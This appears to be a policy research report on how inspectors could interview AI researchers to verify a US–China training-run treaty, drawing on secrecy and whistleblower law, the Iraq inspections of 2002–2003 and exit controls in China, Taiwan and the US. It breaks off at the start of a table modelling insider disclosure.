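If the US government has classified the size of an AI training run, an engineer who worked on it may not tell a verifier. A person may receive classified information only if the government has found them eligible and they need it for official work. A foreign government may receive it only if an American official with the authority to release it approves, and the engineer does not have that authority. The Espionage Act carries up to ten years in prison for each offence and has no exception for disclosures in the public interest.

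A very short answer would not help, because even confirming or acknowledging classified information is an unauthorised disclosure under Directive 3. In the yes-or-no scheme that Harack and colleagues tested, a truthful "no" from this engineer could still be a crime unless the United States had authorised the answer beforehand.

The engineer can lawfully report to an inspector general, an official who investigates wrongdoing inside a department. Federal law protects employees of Pentagon contractors who report serious wrongdoing connected with a contract to an inspector general, a member of Congress or certain other officials. Much intelligence work is not covered by that protection and has its own procedure under a 1998 law. An employee or contractor reports an "urgent concern" to the inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The agency's head then has seven days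 to pass it to the congressional intelligence committees.

This procedure has stalled before. In August 2019 an intelligence officer complained about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine, and the inspector general found the complaint credible and urgent. The acting Director of National Intelligence withheld it from Congress for several weeks after the Justice Department advised that it did not concern an intelligence activity. Congress has since moved to give inspectors general the final say on what is urgent. But a complaint about an oversized training run at a private company might raise the same dispute over what counts as an intelligence activity. A president can also dismiss inspectors general, as Trump did with more than a dozen in January 2025.

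The domestic routes work best when officials or a company have broken the agreement without the president's knowledge, since the report then reaches people who want to stop it. If the president ordered the violation, the engineer's report goes to the people who planned it. A congressional committee might object and try to cut off the money, but its members would also have to keep the secret. A member could reveal the violation in a speech in Congress, because the Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say there, but a verifier would be relying on a politician willing to do so. Senator Mike Gravel did something similar in 1971, when he read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into a subcommittee's record.

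The engineer has more freedom if the oversized run is in the company's commercial laboratory and is entirely unclassified. Secrecy law does not forbid mentioning such a run, though the company's confidentiality rules and export controls may. The duties to report contacts still apply, and the government would learn of a planned meeting with an inspector from the travel report. The government might also treat the inspector as part of a "foreign intelligence entity", which Directive 3 defines broadly enough to include foreign organisations that conduct intelligence activities to acquire American information. An inspector who reports to Beijing could easily fit that definition.

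### What whistleblower law would change

Ordinary AI employees already have weak whistleblower protection. Researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million of equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. The United States has no single federal whistleblower law, and the statutes that protect private employees mostly cover reports of particular kinds of lawbreaking, but many AI dangers are not illegal.

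California's AI safety law, SB 53, is in force, but it protects safety warnings only if they concern risks of catastrophe, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. A training run slightly over a treaty limit would probably not meet that threshold. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments also reduced the number of employees the law covers. As a state law, SB 53 cannot permit anyone to reveal federal secrets.

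The strongest U.S. federal proposal is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced with members of both parties. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law or a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. An employer that retaliated would have to reinstate the person and pay double the lost wages. Company contracts could not remove these rights.

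The bill protects only "lawful" acts. Giving classified information to someone without authority to receive it is unlawful, so the bill would not protect the engineer on the classified project for doing so. It covers disclosures to regulators, law enforcement agencies, the Attorney General, Congress and the employee's own superiors, but does not mention foreign or international bodies. The phrase "regulatory or law enforcement agency" is not expressly limited to American agencies, but Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* takes it to mean federal ones, and a court probably would too.

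What the engineer would have to show also depends on the form of the agreement. If the Senate had approved a treaty and Congress had written the cap into law, exceeding it would violate federal law. If two presidents had merely announced the cap, the engineer would have to show a substantial and specific danger, which is harder when a run is forbidden only because of its size.

The bill also restrains employers, but the government decides who keeps a clearance, so an engineer could win reinstatement and still lack the clearance the job requires. A separate law forbids agencies to revoke a clearance in retaliation for a lawful disclosure. However, the Supreme Court held in 1988 that other bodies generally may not review the merits of a clearance decision, so the engineer would depend mainly on reviews inside the government.

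None of the federal AI proposals had become law by early December 2026. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, and the draft Great American AI Act contains its own version. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The House was due to consider a more general bill for employees of government contractors on 30 November (Newsroom America, *House Returns Monday to Vote on Whistleblower, Transplant and Boxing Bills*, 2026), but postponed it after a quorum objection (Bureaucracy Times, *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill*, 2026).

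The administration was considering much wider use of non-disclosure agreements for federal employees, according to Wagner's *Bill would let federal whistleblowers sue if disciplined over violating NDAs* (2026). Such a change would affect government AI experts more than company staff.

Passing all of these bills would make it safer to complain to the US government, but would not allow complaints to a foreign verifier. A whistleblower clause in a treaty would allow them only if the United States also changed its secrecy rules to match.

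### Using clearance records to choose interviewees

Clearances might still help a verifier because they leave records. The specialist in OpenAI's job advertisement tracks who holds which access, who has been briefed on which programmes and who has had a final debriefing, and keeps the files ready for audit. Few commercial projects document who knows what so carefully. A verifier could ask for a declared programme's access list, agree on interviewees from it and check whether the list has grown faster than the declared work would explain.

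A complete list would be powerful even if the verifier questioned only a few people. If 15 of the 300 people on a list knew about a forbidden run, a verifier who picked 20 names at random would have about a 65 per cent chance of choosing at least one of the 15. That person might lie, but the government could not know in advance whom to prepare.

The calculation fails if the 15 are on a different list. The American government can restrict information to named people through special access programmes, and it may refuse to acknowledge that some of these programmes exist. An inspected state could hand over an accurate list for the declared programme and keep the forbidden run in one it never mentions. The verifier's best chance of discovering this would be to compare the list with other evidence. For example, a known expert in large training runs might have stopped publishing and still work for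 the company, but appear on no list. A violation in an unclassified commercial laboratory would leave no clearance records.

The United States would also hesitate to hand over the names. In 2015 the government revealed that hackers had stolen background-check records on about 21.5 million people, and American officials blamed China. A rival's intelligence service could use a list of everyone with access to a secret AI programme to choose whom to recruit. The verifier could reduce that risk by choosing from numbered entries with job titles and learning a name only when the person arrived for an interview, but this would make it harder to check for missing experts.

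An engineer's secrecy duties are easier to lift than they may appear. The president controls most classification rules and could authorise cleared staff to tell inspectors a few defined facts, such as the size and purpose of a run. Directive 3 leaves it to each agency to regulate its employees' official contacts with foreigners, so an agency could make the interview part of an employee's duties, and the rules on private contacts would not apply. The permission would also have to cover undeclared programmes. Otherwise an engineer could lawfully confirm that the declared run was within the limit but could not lawfully disclose a second, undeclared run.

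## Interviewing scientists abroad, from Iraq in 2002 to draft AI treaties

An AI agreement could override exit controls, secrecy duties and export rules by letting inspectors take researchers and their families abroad and question the researchers alone. UN weapons inspectors had that right in Iraq for the four months before the March 2003 invasion. Most of the scientists they approached would not talk in private, and the inspectors do not appear to have questioned anyone outside the country.

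### What the Security Council allowed

After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and its longer-range missiles. Inspectors worked there until December 1998 and learned a great deal from interviews. But Iraqi officials sometimes sat in and interrupted, which clearly intimidated some interviewees, as Hans Blix told the Council in *An Update on Inspection* (2003). Blix led UNMOVIC, the new UN commission for chemical and biological weapons and missiles, while the IAEA dealt with nuclear weapons.

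The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1441 on 8 November 2002. Paragraph 5 required Iraq to give inspectors private access to anyone they wished to interview, and let the inspectors choose how and where. Inspectors could hold interviews inside or outside Iraq, exclude Iraqi observers, and help interviewees and their families travel. Under paragraph 4, false statements in Iraq's declarations, together with a failure to cooperate, would be a further "material breach" of its obligations.

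On paper, this overrode any Iraqi rule about who could travel or speak. But it could not make anyone talk, and it did not offer asylum or protect people who went home after an interview.

Inspectors first needed the names of people to interview. Iraq gave UNMOVIC about 400 names for its chemical, biological and missile programmes, and later some 80 more, but inspectors in the 1990s had interviewed or known of more than 3,500 people connected with those programmes. According to UNMOVIC's *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003), the first list left out people whom Iraq had named in an earlier declaration. The IAEA received a more complete list. Britain's official Iraq Inquiry quotes the agency as saying that the 430 nuclear staff Iraq named included most of the essential people.

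### How many scientists agreed

Inspections resumed on 27 November 2002. By late January, UNMOVIC had asked 11 people to come to a private interview in Baghdad. All of them insisted on having an Iraqi official present or on meeting at the government's own monitoring office.

On 20 January the Iraqi government promised to encourage people to accept private interviews. Nothing changed until just before Blix's next visit on 8 February. Iraq then announced that three people had changed their minds. According to Reuters, UNMOVIC interviewed three scientists alone and without a tape recorder on 6 and 7 February, about 90 days after the Council had created the right to hold such interviews. The timing suggests that the government influenced who agreed. A scientist who accepts a private interview because an official told them to may not speak any more freely than one who refuses.

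| By this date in 2003 | UNMOVIC had asked for | Private interviews on its terms |
|---|---|---|
| 27 January | 11 people | None |
| 28 February | 28 people | 3 |
| 7 March | 38 people | 10 |
| 18 March, when inspectors left | 54 interviews | 14 |

The last row comes from the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*, and the one above it from Blix's statement to the Council, which CNN (2003) transcribed. The rows are not perfectly comparable, because inspectors asked some people more than once. The IAEA (2003) corrected the count in a January press notice because UNMOVIC had made 16 requests to only 13 people.

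The IAEA interviewed 17 people at places it had chosen. At first the interviewees refused to come without an Iraqi observer. Later they came alone but asked for a tape recording, and only two spoke in private without one. The IAEA still found that most of the interviews significantly helped it understand Iraq's nuclear capabilities. It found no evidence of a nuclear weapons programme, and it turned out that there was none. Interviews may therefore be worth holding even if the state can listen to them afterwards, at least if inspectors can compare the answers with equipment and documents.

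### Why scientists wanted a witness

Blix suggested that people wanted a witness to prove they had said nothing the authorities would dislike. A tape recording would serve the same purpose. In March a chemical researcher insisted on a recording, and UNMOVIC called off the interview. Since 28 February, five private interviews, including this one, had failed over such conditions and nine had gone ahead, according to a joint statement that the IAEA published.

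The inspectors regarded minders and recorders as tools of intimidation, with good reason. But a private interview can endanger a scientist who has nothing to reveal. After four hours alone with foreign inspectors, the scientist cannot show the security services that the conversation was only about fermenters, and is an obvious suspect if inspectors search a warehouse the following week.

The same thing could happen in an AI interview. A Chinese engineer might ask for a colleague to be present, and an American engineer would almost certainly bring a company lawyer. Either request could come from someone hiding a forbidden training run or from someone who wants a witness in case of a leak. Baker and colleagues propose visits of equal length, which would stop the state from guessing who had talked at length, but engineers still couldn't prove they had said nothing.

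### Why nobody went abroad

American officials wanted UNMOVIC to start interviewing Iraqi scientists abroad early. Nadis reports in *Spiriting away scientists* that the Bush administration asked UNMOVIC to court defectors aggressively, and that some officials favoured removing weapons experts by force. Blix replied, "We are not going to abduct anybody."

At the end of February, UNMOVIC was still working out the practical arrangements for interviews abroad. On 7 March, Blix told the Council that it was hard to rule out undue influence on interviews inside Iraq and that UNMOVIC would request interviews abroad "shortly". The IAEA settled its terms for such interviews before inspections stopped. But the UN withdrew its staff on 18 March, and the war began the next day.

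It is therefore unknown whether Iraqi scientists would have spoken more openly in Cyprus or Vienna. The inspectors ran out of time, but Blix had also hesitated for months over interviews abroad, which required willing witnesses. Scientists who would not sit alone with an inspector in a Baghdad hotel would probably have been even harder to persuade to fly abroad with their children.

### The anthrax that scientists were afraid to explain

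After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched for the weapons and questioned the people who had worked on them. Its final report concluded that Iraq had no chemical or biological weapons in March 2003 and had not been trying to rebuild its nuclear programme, as RFE/RL reported in October 2004.

Missing anthrax had been one of the main reasons to think Iraq still had banned weapons. Iraq said it had made about 8,500 litres and destroyed it all in the summer of 1991, but offered little proof. Blix told the Council in January 2003 that Iraq had probably made more than it declared and kept some after that summer, and that this anthrax might still exist. A week later US Secretary of State Colin Powell raised the anthrax at the Council and said, according to Fox News (2015), "This is evidence, not conjecture."

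Rihab Taha, who had run the Al Hakam anthrax plant, could have explained part of the discrepancy, but *'Dr Germ' claims Saddam never planned to use his deadly toxins* (Penketh, 2003) reports that she had refused to meet the inspectors. She later told American interrogators that in April 1991 the staff had moved anthrax from Al Hakam to a bungalow near one of Saddam Hussein's palaces, at Radwaniyah (The Washington Times, 2005). Later that year, she said, they treated it with chemicals to deactivate it and dumped it on land surrounded by barracks of the Special Republican Guard, the unit that protected the regime.

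When Iraq admitted its biological weapons programme in 1995, those involved decided not to disclose that they had dumped anthrax within sight of the palace. According to the Iraq Survey Group's *Bulk BW Agents*, the main reason they gave was fear of telling regime officials, so they were hiding the disposal from their own government as well as from the UN. The Group concluded that this silence had made it impossible for the UN to accept Iraq's account.

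Shortly before the war, Iraq gave UNMOVIC lists of people who had taken part in destroying banned material, including anthrax, but the inspectors left before they could interview them. The scientists first admitted to the undeclared disposal site in 2004, according to UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned*, after the regime they had feared was gone.

Fear does not fully explain the scientists' conduct, because they probably also had a real violation to hide, from twelve years earlier. The Iraq Survey Group judged that Iraq had probably made thousands of litres of undeclared anthrax before 1992, though it saw only a very small chance that any had survived until the war. Its investigators tried repeatedly to confirm how much Iraq had made and could not. Taha was also a prisoner when she gave her account, so she had reason to blame the fallen dictator.

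### How little a refusal proves

The Iraqi figures allow a rough estimate of how much a verifier can learn from a refusal. Of the 54 interviews UNMOVIC requested, 40 (about 74 per cent) did not take place on its terms, even though Iraq no longer had the weapons. Even if every scientist with a weapon to hide refused, a refusal would be only 1.35 times as likely from such a scientist as from one with nothing to hide (1 divided by 0.74). A verifier who initially put the chance of a violation at 50 per cent would raise it to 57 per cent after a refusal.

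This estimate is crude, because some of the 40 may have fallen through for other reasons, such as the evacuation. In late January the inspectors had 11 refusals and no acceptances. The 11 people lived under the same government and had the same reasons to be afraid, so their refusals were closer to one clue than to eleven. Someone who treated each refusal as a separate clue would multiply the odds by 1.35 eleven times and become about 96 per cent sure of weapons that did not exist.

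An exit ban is similarly ambiguous. According to the Iraq Survey Group, Saddam told the heads of state companies to stop key weapons scientists from leaving the country. Ja'far Dhia Ja'far, a former science adviser, said the aim was to keep the scientists' skills available until sanctions ended. He thought the ban was the only step Iraq took to prepare for new weapons programmes. An inspector who noticed it would have had good reason to suspect Saddam's intentions, but would have been wrong to infer that Iraq had a hidden stockpile.

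### What insiders said once they were abroad

UN inspectors did question one senior Iraqi abroad, years before Resolution 1441. In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and the head of Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan with his brother and their families. Iraq's declarations became much more detailed after he left. According to notes of his interview with the inspectors, which became public in early 2003, he said Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons. This was largely true, but the inspectors could not confirm it, and Iraq had lied to them too often for them to accept his word as proof.

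In February 1996 the brothers went home, supposedly after Saddam had promised a pardon. Members of their clan attacked the house where they were being held and killed both men, along with their father, their sister and her children. The Iraq Survey Group does not list the father or sister among those who had fled to Jordan. Any Iraqi scientist offered travel with "family members" in 2003 would have known this story and might have wondered how many relatives the offer covered.

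People who are safe abroad can also mislead a verifier. Rafid al-Janabi, an Iraqi chemical engineer who had sought asylum in Germany, told German intelligence about mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. Powell repeated the story in the same speech in which he discussed the anthrax. UNMOVIC found no such laboratories, and in 2011 al-Janabi admitted he had invented them. An asylum seeker has a reason to offer information that seems valuable, so a treaty that offers asylum for information needs a way to check the information before anyone acts on it.

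### Iran and Mohsen Fakhrizadeh

In Iran the state itself refused to let inspectors interview a scientist. Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a physicist and officer of the Revolutionary Guards, led the country's research on nuclear weapons until its leaders halted the organised programme in late 2003. The IAEA asked to question him about a military physics centre he had headed, and the Security Council noted Iran's refusal when it sanctioned him in Resolution 1747, in March 2007. In 2010 the Council told Iran, in Resolution 1929, to give the IAEA access to the people it asked for. But the resolution had nothing like the Iraqi terms on privacy, foreign travel and families, and Iran still did not produce him.

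The IAEA completed its inquiry in December 2015 without his testimony. Using documents, intelligence from member states and other interviews, it concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to building a nuclear bomb before the end of 2003. It found no credible sign of such work after 2009.

Iran's refusal protected a real secret, though probably an old one by the time the Council acted. Iran also had a legitimate reason to hide its scientists. Assassins killed several of them between 2010 and 2012, and Iranian officials accused the IAEA of leaking names. Fakhrizadeh died in an ambush near Tehran in November 2020, which Iran blamed on Israel.

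The case suggests that a treaty should distinguish between a researcher who declines to talk and a government that will not let the researcher come to the interview. A researcher may be afraid for any number of reasons, but other states can hold a government responsible for its decision. Resolution 1441 blurred this distinction, so Iraq could say that its scientists were choosing freely, while its critics could count each frightened scientist as Iraqi non-cooperation.

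One solution is to hold the regular visits that Baker and colleagues propose, requiring everyone on an agreed list to attend but letting them choose whether to speak. The government would then be responsible for any absence, and a person's silence would not prove anything.

### The AI proposals

Scher and Thiergart want inspectors to interview AI staff in neutral places, with guarantees of privacy and safety. For whistleblowers, they suggest asylum and reporting channels that can withstand intense state surveillance. They rate feasibility as high, which is fair in that nothing new has to be invented. But in Iraq, inspectors held their first private interview three months after gaining the legal right to it, while an army was assembling on the border. Scher and Thiergart assume strong political will on both sides, which Iraq lacked. Even if a government were willing, its researchers might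 not believe the guarantees.

A more detailed draft treaty, published online, accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that nobody should build superhuman AI with present methods. The treaty would ban some kinds of AI research and create an international agency to check compliance. Yudkowsky and Soares work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which also published the draft agreement discussed earlier.

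Under Article IX, the agency's methods "could include" interviewing researchers who used to work on banned topics or now work on related ones, monitoring where they are and who employs them, and placing auditors in high-risk organisations. Member states "will assist". The article is much weaker than Resolution 1441 because it does not give the agency a right to choose where interviews take place, exclude officials or bring interviewees' families. A state could offer interviews in a government office with an official present and claim to be assisting.

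*Article X* is stronger, but it protects whistleblowers, meaning people who in good faith give the agency or a member state credible information about a violation or another extreme danger. States must prevent retaliation against them and offer them and their families travel documents, safe transit, and asylum or humanitarian protection.

| Obstacle | Relevant wording in the draft treaty | What is missing |
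|---|---|---|
| Exit approval and exit bans | No "restriction of movement" as retaliation, and safe-conduct documents for whistleblowers | A right to leave before disclosing anything |
| Company confidentiality | Contract terms that limit protected disclosures are void | Cover for routine interview answers |
| Duties under a security clearance | No civil or criminal action as retaliation | Express permission to reveal classified facts |
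| Export rules | The same ban on civil and criminal action | An exception for explaining controlled technology |
| Threats to relatives | Protection for family and close associates, with asylum for families | A way to get relatives out first |

### Which rules the clauses would override

The draft would leave exit approval largely intact. Suppose an engineer in Hangzhou needs permission for every trip and has not yet told the agency anything. Officials who refuse permission are not retaliating, since they applied the same rule to the engineer last year. The safe-conduct clause might help, but the engineer would have to identify themselves to someone as a whistleblower before getting the documents, and the draft does not expressly require border officers to honour those documents.

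Governments could use the monitoring in Article IX as a new justification for exit controls. A government that already tracks its leading researchers' trips could say it was helping the agency keep track of them. To prevent this, the treaty would need to guarantee that any researcher the agency invites, and the researcher's household, can leave the country within a fixed number of days, regardless of national law.

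Contracts are the easiest obstacle to remove, because Article X makes them unenforceable against protected disclosures. American secrecy law is harder to overcome. Article X arguably forbids prosecuting a whistleblower who reveals a classified violation, since it lists criminal action as retaliation. But a court would probably ask whether the government was punishing the report or enforcing an ordinary secrecy law. Unless Congress changed that law, an engineer with a security clearance would take a serious risk by reporting a violation outside the lawful routes to an inspector general or Congress.

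Article X might not apply to an American engineer who reveals controlled technology while showing that a laboratory is following the rules, because the engineer has not disclosed a violation. If so, the draft would protect people who report violations better than people who truthfully deny them, although the inspectors in Iraq most needed truthful denials.

Good interviews depend on detail. UNMOVIC found that its inspectors often asked vague questions in the hope of a revealing answer, which did not work. Interpreters caused further errors, some recordings were unusable, and inspectors who compared notes afterwards had understood the same conversation differently. UNMOVIC concluded that interviewers need to know the subject thoroughly and plan who asks what. In AI, detailed questions would quickly lead to unpublished methods, so any exemption from secrecy and export rules would have to cover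 routine interviews as well as reports of violations.

The draft also says little about researchers who took part in a violation. Article IX requires each state to have an agency that penalises banned research, so researchers who answer interview questions honestly could be confessing to an offence. Article X might protect participants who come forward in good faith, but it does not say so explicitly. Taha and the Al Hakam staff were in a similar position, because the best witnesses to the anthrax disposal had carried it out and then lied about it. Without an explicit amnesty for first disclosures, the people who know most would have the strongest reason to keep quiet, though an amnesty would let some guilty people escape punishment.

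### Relatives who stay behind

Article X treats harm to a whistleblower's relatives as a violation of the treaty. This is an improvement on Resolution 1441, which only let inspectors help families travel. But relatives who stay at home depend for protection on the government that has just been accused of cheating. The agency might never learn that a brother had lost his job or that the police had questioned a parent, and if it did, officials could give another reason.

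Asylum solves the problem only for people who can reach it. A researcher's spouse and children would have to leave with the researcher or earlier, which is harder now that China reportedly requires some AI executives' families to get permission even for short trips. If families applied to leave only when someone had something to report, the application would alert the state.

Regular visits could help here too, since one family's departure would not stand out if every researcher on the list travelled twice a year with their household. This would be expensive and disruptive, and many families would resent it. It would also leave out parents, siblings and friends. Article X covers some of them as "close associates", but bringing them to every interview would be unrealistic.

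Few governments today would kill a defector, as Saddam's clan killed Hussein Kamel. But they can apply quieter pressure, such as refusing a scientist a passport or blocking a promotion. These measures are less frightening but harder for a verifier to detect and prove.

### Why a state would agree

Iraq had little choice but to accept Resolution 1441. It had lost a war and was under sanctions, and the United States was preparing to invade. UNMOVIC warned that many lessons from such an inspection regime may not apply to others. Neither the United States nor China would accept comparable terms under threat from the other, so each would need a reason to want them.

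The best reason for a state to allow interviews abroad is that it may need believable witnesses to show that it has kept the rules. Iraq had destroyed its weapons without supervision and could not prove it with documents. UNMOVIC calls proving a negative very difficult and in many cases impossible, and contrasts Iraq with South Africa and Libya, which admitted their past programmes and invited inspectors in. Iraq's controls on its scientists kept them silent about the dumping at Radwaniyah and made their denials worthless as evidence. If they had been able to describe the dumping without fear, Iraq could have removed one of the main suspicions against it.

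An AI company's engineers could similarly help clear a government under suspicion. Satellite images might show a new data centre drawing enough power for a forbidden training run, while the engineers know that it is used only to answer customers' questions. The other side would be more likely to believe them if it knew they could have said the opposite and stayed safely abroad.

But a government would take a considerable risk by sending its most valuable researchers, with their families, to a place where foreign officials offer asylum. Some might leave for better pay and claim to be whistleblowers. The draft requires good faith and credible information, but it is unclear who would decide whether a claim met that test once the researcher was abroad.

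Governments would also suspect the interviewers of spying. Member states supplied and paid most of the inspectors who worked in Iraq before 1999, and UNMOVIC acknowledges a strong perception that the United States had compromised the earlier inspection body. UNMOVIC therefore hired its own staff and accepted intelligence from governments without sharing any in return. Iraqi officials still complained in 2003 that its questions served intelligence purposes. An AI agency could copy those staffing rules, but the best interviewers would be AI experts, most of whom have worked for a company or government with an interest in the answers.

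Article X also limits surprise visits to suspected sites. A majority of the agency's executive council must approve each visit, and both the inspected state and the state that requested it must approve the team. Inspectors may make at most 20 visits a year in any country unless the council changes the limit. Similar limits might make interviews acceptable too. Two rivals could agree on equal numbers of interviewees, a short list of questions, and a veto for each side over the other's interviewers. The veto would reassure governments, but they could also use it to keep out the people who ask the best questions.

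Asylum will probably be the hardest clause to agree on, because a government that signed it would be helping its own citizens defect. States might instead accept interviews abroad with a promise of safe return and leave asylum to each country's ordinary law. That arrangement would suit researchers with no violation to report, but someone who knew of one would have much less reason to trust it.

### The talks between the United States and China

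The dialogue that the United States and China announced in September 2026 does not appear to have dealt with any of this. The incident channel described in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, September 2026) does not require either government to let its researchers speak to the other side.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account stressed keeping AI under human control. Neither government has publicly mentioned interviews, safe travel for researchers or exceptions to secrecy and export rules. Officials may have raised these topics privately, but the two sides have little reason to negotiate over who may be questioned until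 they agree on a limit that needs checking.

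## What the restrictions have in common and how much evidence they remove

One researcher can be subject to the rules of several governments, so a treaty clause on interviews would have to override more than one government's rules. A Chinese citizen working in California may need an export licence to see certain code, a new visa to return from a trip abroad and, after a visit home, permission to leave China. How much evidence a verifier loses depends on how many insiders face restrictions like these and what they would otherwise have said.

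### Does only China control departure?

*China Will Restrict Exit for Technology Cases from September 15* (Hamamoto, 2026) compares the rules of China, the United States and Japan for Japanese companies. All three countries have rules that treat handing technology to a foreigner at home as an export, although China had suspended its version until 10 November 2026. Hamamoto writes that "for now, China alone" controls whether the person who holds the technology may leave, and lists the United States as having no such provision.

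That comparison leaves out Taiwan, which has required some technology staff to get approval for trips to mainland China since 28 April 2023, according to Taiwan News (2023). That was about three years before the first reports of exit approval at private Chinese AI companies. The rule is in Article 9 of Taiwan's Cross-Strait Act and covers people who work on "national core key technologies" with substantial government funding, or who left such work less than three years ago. A panel drawn from the interior and justice ministries, the National Security Bureau, the Mainland Affairs Council and other agencies reviews the applications.

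A regulation sets the funding threshold at more than half of a project's budget. The organisation running the project must name the principal investigator and everyone who could know the technical secrets. The funding agency then sends the names to the immigration service and notifies the people named.

The government announced the first 22 technologies in December 2023 (Mao, Yu and Tien, 2026, *Investing In... 2026*), so the rule had no published list for about seven months. A year later, the Taipei Times (2024) reported plans to add AI chip design and nine other items. In November 2026, the government proposed expanding the list from 42 items to 46 (DIGITIMES, 2026).

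Applicants must file seven working days before the trip, with an invitation letter and an itinerary, according to an official flow chart. They need permission even to change planes on the mainland. After returning, travellers must report on the trip, including any attempt to threaten or entice them into breaking the law. Going without permission carries a fine of NT$2 million to NT$10 million (roughly $65,000 to $325,000).

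Taiwan's rule is much narrower than the Chinese practice. It restricts travel only to China, so an engineer on the register can fly to Geneva without asking the panel, and the rule would barely affect a verifier with an office in Switzerland. An engineer would need approval for an interview in Beijing, but the flow chart lists work-related meetings among the accepted reasons. The rule doesn't cover engineers on company-funded projects, who probably include most of the staff at Taiwan's chipmakers. The government publishes the rule, and the immigration agency's register form records which technology each person works on and when the control ends.

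American law also lets officers stop a foreigner from leaving if an enemy or "potential enemy" might use the person's technical or scientific knowledge to defeat American or allied military operations (eCFR, *Control of Aliens Departing from the United States*, text in force in July 2026). They can also stop a foreigner who has information about national defence and seems likely to disclose it. The officer serves a written order, which becomes final after 15 days unless the person asks for a hearing. At the hearing the person may bring a lawyer and question witnesses, but the government can withhold confidential evidence.

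The rule applies to everyone who is not an American citizen or national, including green-card holders, whom the deemed export rule exempts. A Chinese engineer with a green card could lawfully learn everything about a company's training method and then, at least on paper, not be allowed to take that knowledge back to China.

No recent use of the rule against an AI researcher appears to be public. Its text still mentions the Canal Zone and an immigration service that Congress abolished more than twenty years ago, so it may be largely dormant. The rule does not apply to American citizens, but the State Department can revoke their passports for national security reasons. The Supreme Court upheld that power in 1981 in the case of Philip Agee, a former CIA officer who was exposing agents abroad.

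### Qian Xuesen, 1950 to 1955

The United States has in practice stopped scientists from leaving the country. Qian Xuesen (spelled Tsien Hsue-shen in older sources) came from China on a scholarship in 1935 and became a leading rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). In 1950, during the anti-communist investigations of the McCarthy era, officials withdrew his security clearance. He decided to return to China, but the government forbade him to leave.

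Linda Hall Library, a science library in Missouri, describes his next five years as effectively house arrest, although he could still teach at Caltech. He left in September 1955, which the library says was in exchange for 11 American prisoners from the Korean War era. According to Seton Hall University, the government kept about 120 Chinese intellectuals from leaving.

The current departure rule dates from 1957, after officials stopped Qian from leaving, but it gives them much the same power they used against him. In 2025, Chinese officials warned AI executives that the United States might detain them for diplomatic leverage, and the officials may have had Qian's case in mind as a precedent.

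Qian went on to lead China's rocket programme. Five years without access to secret work had made his information old, but he still had the skills China needed most. A verifier would need current knowledge more than general ability. Restricting a researcher for two years may therefore barely slow a foreign competitor who hopes to hire them, but destroy most of their value as a witness.

So Hamamoto's claim is too strong. China's controls still stand out because they reportedly currently cover private AI staff, whatever their destination, and some of their spouses and children.

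### The restrictions compared

| Restriction | What it blocks | Who decides | Is the rule public? | Channels it closes or narrows | Could inspectors get a waiver? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese exit approval | Trips abroad without permission by listed AI staff and some relatives | Government agencies, not clearly identified | No | Interviews abroad, conferences, job moves, emigration | Yes, if agencies approve the trips in advance |
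| Chinese exit ban on the technology ground | All departures by a named citizen | Commerce ministry and other State Council departments | Yes, but officials may withhold notice of a ban | The same, for as long as the ban lasts | Yes, since each ban is optional |
| US deemed export rule | Foreigners' access to controlled technology and source code | Commerce Department | Yes, apart from private letters to companies | Foreign insiders, technical answers in interviews | Yes, chemical weapons inspections offer a model |
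| US visa rules | Entry by certain foreigners | President and State Department | Partly, since officials don't publish all the criteria | Conferences, job moves into the country | Yes, through exemptions for named visitors |
| US security clearance | Disclosure of secrets, and private trips without approval | Agency that sponsors the clearance | Yes, but access lists may be secret | Whistleblowing, interviews, private foreign contact | Yes, if the president authorises defined answers |
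| Taiwan's approval rule | Trips to mainland China without permission by registered staff | Panel of several agencies | Yes | Meetings and job moves on the mainland | Yes, work meetings are already an accepted reason |
| US departure control | Departure of foreigners with militarily useful knowledge | Immigration officials, after a hearing if requested | Yes | Interviews abroad, return home | Yes, the rule allows exceptions in the national interest |

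Each of these governments could accommodate inspectors while keeping its rule, which is encouraging for treaty drafters. But the power to waive the rule (last column) belongs to the state under inspection, often to several of its agencies. Song and Guan point out that an employer's approval of a trip does not prevent another Chinese authority from imposing an exit ban. Similarly, an American agency could authorise a cleared engineer to answer a question even though the answer still needs an export licence. A useful waiver would have to bind every agency and take effect before the inspectors choose whom to invite.

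No single rule closes every channel, so a state that wanted to silence its insiders would need controls on both movement and speech, which China already has.

### A list of 40 people among 200 insiders

The loss of evidence depends on how many insiders the government restricts and how many it leaves alone. If insiders act independently, the yearly chance that at least one of them discloses a violation is

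1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the chance that insider *i* discloses it during the year. The symbol ∏ means that the chances of each person staying silent are multiplied together, which gives the chance that everyone does.

Suppose that 200 people know of a violation and each has a 1 per cent chance of disclosing it in a year. Suppose also that a travel restriction cuts that chance to 0.1 per cent for anyone on the government's list. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured how often AI insiders would report a treaty violation or how much an exit ban would deter them.

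| Whom the government restricts | Average number of disclosures a year | Chance of at least one in a year | Chance of at least one in three months |
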